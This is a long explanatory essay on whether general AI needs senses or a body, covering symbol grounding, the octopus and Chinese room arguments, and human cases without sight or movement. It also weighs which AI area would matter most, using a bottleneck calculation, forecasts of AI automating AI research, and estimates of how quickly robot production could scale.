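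None of this quite refutes the claim about language alone, because the leading models of 2026 also learn from images and from the results of their own attempts. GPT-4 allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI tested one version trained on images and one trained without them. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, notes that the two usually got equal or very similar results in written exams. Learning from images evidently added little to performance on tasks that people can put into words.

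In the Robot Olympics experiment, an ordinary vision-language model couldn't complete any of the physical tasks, even after training on demonstrations of them. LeCun seems to be right that text contains little information about how to move, but he greatly underestimated how much else could be learned from it.

### Symbol grounding

A system might give good answers without knowing what they mean. In 1990 Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his question of how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols you don't know. The argument is:

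1. A word means something to a system only if the system can connect it to the thing it stands for.
2. A system that has only ever processed text can connect words only to other words.
3. So its words mean nothing to it, however sensible they look to us.

Brooks illustrates the problem with a program that stores the facts that every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, and derives that every cat is an animal. If a programmer renames the three categories g0537, g0083 and g0028, the program works exactly as before, because only the person reading the output connects "cat" with real cats.

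Harnad's remedy was to ground a basic set of words in the senses and define the rest in terms of them. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it gets very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

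Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back a compliment that B often used. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. These intentions usually concern things outside language, such as bears. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the expressions, so in their view it could not learn the relation however long it eavesdropped.

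Bender and Koller also used the thought experiment to predict that a system of this kind will eventually reveal that it lacks understanding. This looked plausible in 2020, when they asked OpenAI's GPT-2 what to do about the bear and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult.

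One can still maintain that the octopus gives good advice without understanding it, but one can no longer use its answers as evidence that it doesn't understand. Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems that learn only from the form of language. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code paired with tests that state what the code should do. Today's leading models learn from both, so the argument as stated doesn't apply to those models.

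### Would a camera help?

The philosopher John Searle would say that photographs make no difference. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle argued that neither the person nor the whole room understands Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that he thought the same would be true if the room had cameras and microphones. A camera sends numbers to the computer, and these are just more symbols to process. Anyone who rejects language models on Searle's grounds therefore can't propose a robot body as the solution.

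Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related objection to Harnad. Connecting the word "coconut" to a stored image of a coconut links two things inside the system, but something still has to connect either of them to real coconuts. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and argue that the one that matters here is reference, the link between a representation and what it is about.

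Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a suitable causal history can link a language model's words to the world without a body. People saw, opened and ate coconuts, and then wrote about them. Those texts shaped the model's internal vectors, and people's ratings of its answers shaped them further. A causal history isn't enough by itself, since a photocopied article about coconuts also has one that leads back to coconuts. But training has also adjusted the model's internal states so that its answers fit the facts about coconuts, while nothing in a photocopier changes in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's words can be about the world, and leave open whether it understands them.

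### Could a being without senses think?

Chalmers considers a more general argument against language models:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Thinking requires senses, or at least having had them.
3. So language models can't think.

Chalmers rejects the claim that thinking requires senses. His counterexample is a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and can't form mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they could not touch each other. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed.

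It seems possible for a pure thinker to start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers finds nothing in philosophy or cognitive science that rules this out. Research suggests that some human concepts, such as "red", depend partly on the senses, but it doesn't suggest that "two" must.

A pure thinker could think about itself, numbers and causes, but could not fully grasp redness, pain or dancing. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him. Chalmers then supposes that it can exchange text, which would let it read about Obama and think about him, because a chain of speakers would link the name back to him. Most people think about Napoleon in the same way. The thinker would still know "red" only from descriptions, as someone who has always lived in a black-and-white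 room might.

The argument relies on our ability to imagine a pure thinker, which is weak evidence that one could exist, since people can also imagine water that isn't made of hydrogen and oxygen. If thinking turned out to depend on the senses in some hidden way, the imagined being would only be doing something that resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that a machine doing this would still be on a par with a human thinker. That is enough for most definitions of AGI, because they concern what a system can do. But Chalmers has removed only one reason for denying that language models think, and says explicitly that this doesn't prove they do.

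### People who cannot see, hear or move

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a well-known author. An article in Big Think uses her case to argue that words also get their meaning from their relations to other words. But Keller could still touch, taste and smell. She wrote that she grasped what words were when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, which is close to what Harnad recommended.

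Blind children show more clearly how much people can learn from language. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl who had been blind almost from birth. When told to "look up", she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. She had connected "look" to touch. She also learned that objects have colours but ideas don't, which she could only have learned from what people said. A language model can presumably learn such facts in a similar way, but without hands it can't connect "look" to touch as Kelli did.

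Skilled movement is evidently not necessary for a person to develop an exceptional command of language. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had severe cerebral palsy from birth and little control over his body. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead, and won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for *Under the Eye of the Clock*. Nolan is a better test of whether a great mind needs a body that can move than Stephen Hawking, the usual example, because Hawking was about 21 when his illness was diagnosed and had grown up walking and handling things.

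These cases show that people can do without sight, hearing or much movement, but not that they can do without all of them. Chalmers thinks that a person born with no senses at all, including the sense of their own body, would very likely never learn to think. The human cases are also hard to apply to machines, because a blind or paralysed child has a brain that evolved in creatures that saw and moved, while a neural network starts with random weights. These cases don't show whether the network needs more experience to make up for that, or whether it can get what it needs from an amount of text no child could read.

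### Does a system without a body count as general?

Some people think that general intelligence requires a body by definition:

1. A generally intelligent system can do nearly everything that people use their intelligence for.
2. People use their intelligence for physical tasks, such as cooking and repairing engines.
3. A system without a body can't do these.
4. So it isn't generally intelligent.

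In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and reject this argument. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that nobody thought less of Hawking's mind because of his physical limitations (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous). They see the demand for a body as a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI.

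Readers of Daily Nous raised two good objections. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues had themselves defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so it was odd for them to complain of human-centred bias. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive ability, the radio alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent by their definition. Will Conner suggested that people care about bodies because a body lets a system act, observe the result and adapt. That is a better reason to want a body, but software can also provide such feedback. A coding agent adapts to its surroundings when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

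### Wilson, LeCun and the house cat

An exchange in July 2026 shows how easily people mix up definitions and facts. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that current AI systems beat most people on most problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun, a professor there, replied that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat.

Both could be right. A cat can't solve problems on paper, and solving them doesn't require jumping onto a shelf. The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate the claims involved:

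| Claim | What would settle it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats most people on most paper problems | Tests | Largely true, though models still make careless mistakes and count badly in pictures |
| No robot copes with the physical world as well as a cat | Tests | True of moving around unfamiliar places, but cats can't fold shirts or tie knots |
| A system needs both kinds of skill to be "general" | A choice of definition | None needed |
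| Without a cat's grasp of the physical world, AI will hit a limit on paper too | Future results | Disputed |

The cat comparison is a strange argument against generality, given LeCun's own view of the word "general". In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun says that human intelligence isn't general at all, since a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes dropping the term AGI and judging systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how many they can learn. If even people aren't general, cats aren't either, so the comparison can show only that AI lacks some particular skills, however important they are.

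Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a tiny share of all possible problems. This is true, but most definitions of AGI require only the range of tasks that people can do, so this dispute is about the meaning of the word "general".

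The factual disagreement is about whether a lack of physical understanding limits other kinds of thinking. LeCun expects systems without this understanding to keep failing at common sense and everyday planning. One could test this with written problems about physical tasks, such as whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase, or in what order to load a van. If models solved these as well as removal workers do, but robots still failed at the tasks themselves, the robots' problem would be movement rather than understanding. Existing results are mixed. Models have caught up with people at drawing floor plans from photographs, but they are still far behind on inferences that people make at a glance.

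### Is a body needed to be useful?

The argument about usefulness has the most obvious premises:

1. Much valuable work consists of moving or changing physical things.
2. Only a system with sensors and actuators can do this work itself.
3. So AI without them will leave much valuable work undone.

A system that can't do physical work itself can still instruct someone who can. For example, a model that diagnoses a fault in a boiler is useful if a plumber can follow its advice. But the repair still requires the plumber's physical skill, so the number of plumbers limits how many boilers get fixed.

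The sensors and actuators don't have to resemble an animal's body either. LeCun's company plans to work on controlling industrial processes as well as robots. A program that runs a chemical plant needs thermometers and valves, and it has to predict what will happen when it opens a valve, but it doesn't need arms, legs or eyes.

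## Which area would matter most

When a model diagnoses a faulty boiler and a plumber repairs it, the house gets warm only because both did their part, so it makes little sense to ask which of them mattered more. The same difficulty arises when people ask which area of AI would matter most to AGI. The question has four possible meanings:

- Necessity: which area could a general system not lack?
- Bottleneck: which area's weakness would hold the system back most?
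- Source: which area gives rise to ability in the others?
- Impact: which area would give the system the most effect on the world?

The answers can differ. A restaurant can't do without a kitchen, but it may be losing customers because its waiters are slow.

### What a general system could not lack

Reasoning and decision-making is the area most likely to be indispensable to artificial general intelligence. Blind people and paralysed people can be generally intelligent, which suggests that an AI system could be too without sight or movement. A system that could see and move but could not draw conclusions or choose what to do would not be generally intelligent.

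A system needs some input, because it can't reason about its situation without information about it, and some output, because it can't do any task without affecting something outside itself. These are the arguments for perception and movement as the most important area, but text can serve as both input and output, as it does for a model that proves theorems.

Prediction has a better case, because a system choosing between actions needs some idea of what each would lead to, and the expected-utility rule can't work without probabilities. An agent trained in one of the Dreamer world models can act without predicting anything, because it has practised the right responses, but it would struggle with a goal it had never practised. Prediction may therefore be as indispensable as reasoning, or it may be part of reasoning.

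Reasoning comes out as the most important area partly because it covers almost everything between input and output, so removing it would remove most of the mind. Testing whether each area is necessary also shows which areas AGI needs without ranking them. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so hearing is as necessary as reasoning.

### What would hold it back

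Suppose a robot has to replace a worn valve in the boiler. It diagnoses the fault correctly 99% of the time (reasoning), finds the valve 95% of the time (vision), puts the steps in the right order 99% of the time (planning), and fits the new valve 60% of the time (manipulation). The job succeeds only if all four succeed:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56

| Improvement | Success rate of the whole job |
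|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Perfect vision | 59% |
| Perfect reasoning, vision and planning | 60% |
| Manipulation raised to 70% | 65% |
| Perfect manipulation | 93% |

Each extra percentage point of manipulation adds 0.93 points to the total, while each extra point of vision adds only 0.59. In a calculation like this, a point gained in the weakest component always adds the most, but it may not be the best investment. Perfecting vision would add about as much as raising manipulation from 60% to 63%, so a company should compare the cost of each.

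The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that the robot is no more likely to fumble the valve on jobs where another component has failed. That assumption would be wrong if dark, cramped cupboards caused most failures of every kind. The robot would succeed 60% of the time if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 53% if they never coincided. In both cases, improving manipulation to 70% would still help more than perfect vision.

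The ranking is less reliable when one component can correct or cause another's failures. If the planner detects a fumble and the robot tries once more, with the same chance of success and no damage done, manipulation effectively rises to 84% and the whole job to 78%. A better planner would then have fixed most of the failures that had been attributed to the hand. Vision errors may also cause some fumbles, since a gripper will miss if the camera's estimate is a few millimetres out. Zhang and colleagues found that the vision part was the main weakness of their robot controllers.

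The bottleneck also depends on the task. Manipulation is the obvious bottleneck for housework, since Gemini Robotics 2.5 swept up rubbish in only about half its attempts. For office work involving pictures, it may be perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. Prediction could limit physical jobs with many steps, because its errors accumulate. Reasoning seems most likely to be the bottleneck in loosely defined jobs that last for weeks, such as running a shop, where judgement matters more than solving any single problem. Such jobs also need memory and learning, which belong to none of the four areas.

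### Where ability in the other areas comes from

An area could also matter because skill in it improves performance in other areas. RT-2 supports the case for perception, since training on web images and text more than quadrupled the robot model's success in unfamiliar conditions. Coding agents that now write programs for robots support the case for reasoning. The best argument for movement is that a robot can push a glass and record what the push caused, whereas a model trained only on videos can only infer which event caused which.

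Prediction may have the best claim to matter most, because a system can practise it on any data, without labels. Language models gained much of their knowledge by predicting the next token, and V-JEPA 2 learned to plan a robot's movements after predicting hidden parts of videos. But the skills a model learns this way depend on the data, so predicting text doesn't teach it to grip a cup. Prediction is therefore more a method that several areas share, like the neural network, than a skill that carries over between them.

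Skills transfer too unevenly between areas for any one area to produce the rest directly. But reasoning could advance the others indirectly. A system good enough at research could invent better ways to train robots, even if its own skill at mathematics did nothing to improve a robot's grip.

### Reasoning as a way to automate AI research

This indirect route is also the main argument that reasoning and coding would have the greatest effect on the world:

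1. AI research consists largely of reasoning and writing code, which models already do well.
2. Once AI can do this research, a company can run thousands of copies of it day and night.
3. The copies will find better ways to build AI, including AI that sees and controls robots.
4. So progress in reasoning and coding will bring progress in the other areas.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, for the process to sustain itself, doubling research effort with the same number of chips must at least double the quality of the algorithms. Suppose a company increases its automated researchers from 1,000 to 2,000. If this makes the algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run 4,000 researchers, then 8,000, and so on. If it makes them only 1.5 times as efficient, the number rises from 2,000 to 3,000, then 3,800, and levels off at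 about 5,300. Data on past research are compatible with both cases, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the condition holds.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

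The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that robots are improving faster.

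### When might AI take over AI research?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

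They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff think AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution to software research per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
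| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several methods depend on data from the same company. Even with its most aggressive settings, the full model had assigned the observed speed-up a probability of less than 4%, which is a good reason to revise a forecast but also to be careful with the model's new dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

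Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a discussion between him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from the world. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't show that AI would make many tenfold improvements before progress stalled. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects problems such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

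Other researchers have suggested further obstacles. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports what three of them considered the most likely reason if AI ability has not exploded by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested a new version of Moravec's paradox, in which models excel on every benchmark but never quite cope with the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to models' poor judgement in research. Charlie O'Neill, who works on model training at Baseten, thought that further progress might need a fundamentally new method that existing AI can't invent.

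### Experiments and work that need hands

Even a brilliant automated researcher has to wait for experiments. Suppose developing a better way to fold shirts takes five days of thinking and coding and five days of trials with a robot. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project still takes 5.5 days, and more intelligence can't bring the total below five unless it also reduces the need for trials. Running trials in parallel would help but requires more robots. Simulation can replace some trials, though less reliably for folding shirts than for walking.

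The effect of AI on the economy also depends on how much work needs hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By the same arithmetic, an AI without a body could only triple production if a third of all work needs hands, and only double it if half does. This is the best argument for ranking motion and manipulation first.

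Binder answers that robots will follow once AI can do every remote job. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and a system with these skills could also operate a robot. Binder adds that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s.

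The point about hardware is convincing, since Physical Intelligence's teleoperators folded about 81% of their shirts with industrial arms they had never used for folding. The point about skill is weaker, because an engineer can design a valve without being able to fit one. Controlling a robot from a distance is itself a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could operate robots. But that makes the argument circular, because it was supposed to show how the AI would gain that skill.

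### How quickly could robots multiply?

If robots could do most manual work, they would be cheap compared with wages. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that does the work of a person paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Manufacturers would still have to build the robots, and estimates of how fast they could do so vary enormously.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories make about three million of one type a year and a humanoid needs six of them, so current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry uses any. New factories take six to nine months to build in China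 at best, and usually over two years in the West.

| Estimate | Method | Humanoid robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Count parts and allow time to build factories | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5–10 million plausible |
| Denain and Rivière | Apply growth rates from past surges in demand, such as wartime tank production | 10–30 million by the end of 2030 |
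| Todd | Convert industrial capacity, especially car factories, based on the amount of material they process | 1 billion, possibly within five years |

Denain and Rivière assume that demand surges at the end of 2027. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) gives the much higher figure. Counting parts seems the better method for the first few years, since a converted car factory can't assemble robots without reducers. If three million robots worked around the clock at human speed, they would do the work of about 13 million full-time employees. Billions of people do physical work, so one year's production would replace less than 1% of them.

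Growth could become much faster once robots build robots. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could double in size. Suppose such an economy has $100 billion worth of machines and buildings, which produce another $56 billion worth a year after replacing what wears out. If it reinvests everything, it grows at 0.56 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.2 years. Binder's estimate assumes present production methods and working hours.

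Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only to 2.1 years, so robots' ability to do the work matters far more than their cost. Better use of existing methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to the third part of Binder's series. But today's economy makes too few machines to grow this fast immediately. In the second part, energy production takes about four years to double after full automation, and the number of robots passes 20 million at around the same time.

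Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at the institute Forethought, argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* outlines three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then automated factories reproduce themselves, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. One reason to agree with Davidson and MacAskill is that a factory can build a second factory without a new idea, whereas better software usually requires one.

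These calculations assume that AI and robots can do all the necessary work. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Some industries may also be slow to respond. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that an AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed probably would not greatly speed up the production of advanced chips within a decade. If so, automated researchers would have to make most of their progress through better algorithms.

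### How the ranking changes with the definition and the date

Whether AGI requires manipulation depends on the definition. Todd quotes OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this definition could include a system without a body if less than half of this work, by value, needs hands. Todd reads it more strictly, as requiring that employers would prefer AI for almost any job, which would exclude such a system.

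| Definition | Areas a system could not lack | Likely bottleneck in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Reasoning and perception | Visual detail, or lasting memory |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI), read literally | Reasoning, and perhaps manipulation | Depends on how much work needs hands |
| Almost any job (Todd's reading of OpenAI) | All of them | Manipulation |
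| Everything people can do in the real world (Harnad) | All of them | Manipulation |

The ranking by impact also changes over time. Todd's milestones begin with automating coding and AI research, continue with remote work and science, and end with AI that builds its own chips and power supply and does most physical work. Reasoning matters most for the early milestones and manipulation for the last ones. In early 2026, Todd gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029.

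If Lifland and colleagues are right, automated research could arrive years before there are enough robots to affect physical work much. On Erdil's dates, automated research and robotics could develop side by side. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed as early as 2027, so robots could be doing useful work long before AI can do every job. In that case, direct work on manipulation would be more valuable, because people couldn't rely on automated researchers to solve the problem soon.

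The bottleneck also changes as individual areas improve. In 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion but could not reliably recognise a cat, and in 2020 programs that recognised cats very well still failed most of Chollet's puzzles. If the robot in the boiler example learned to fit the valve 96% of the time, the whole job would succeed 89% of the time, and vision would then be its weakest component.
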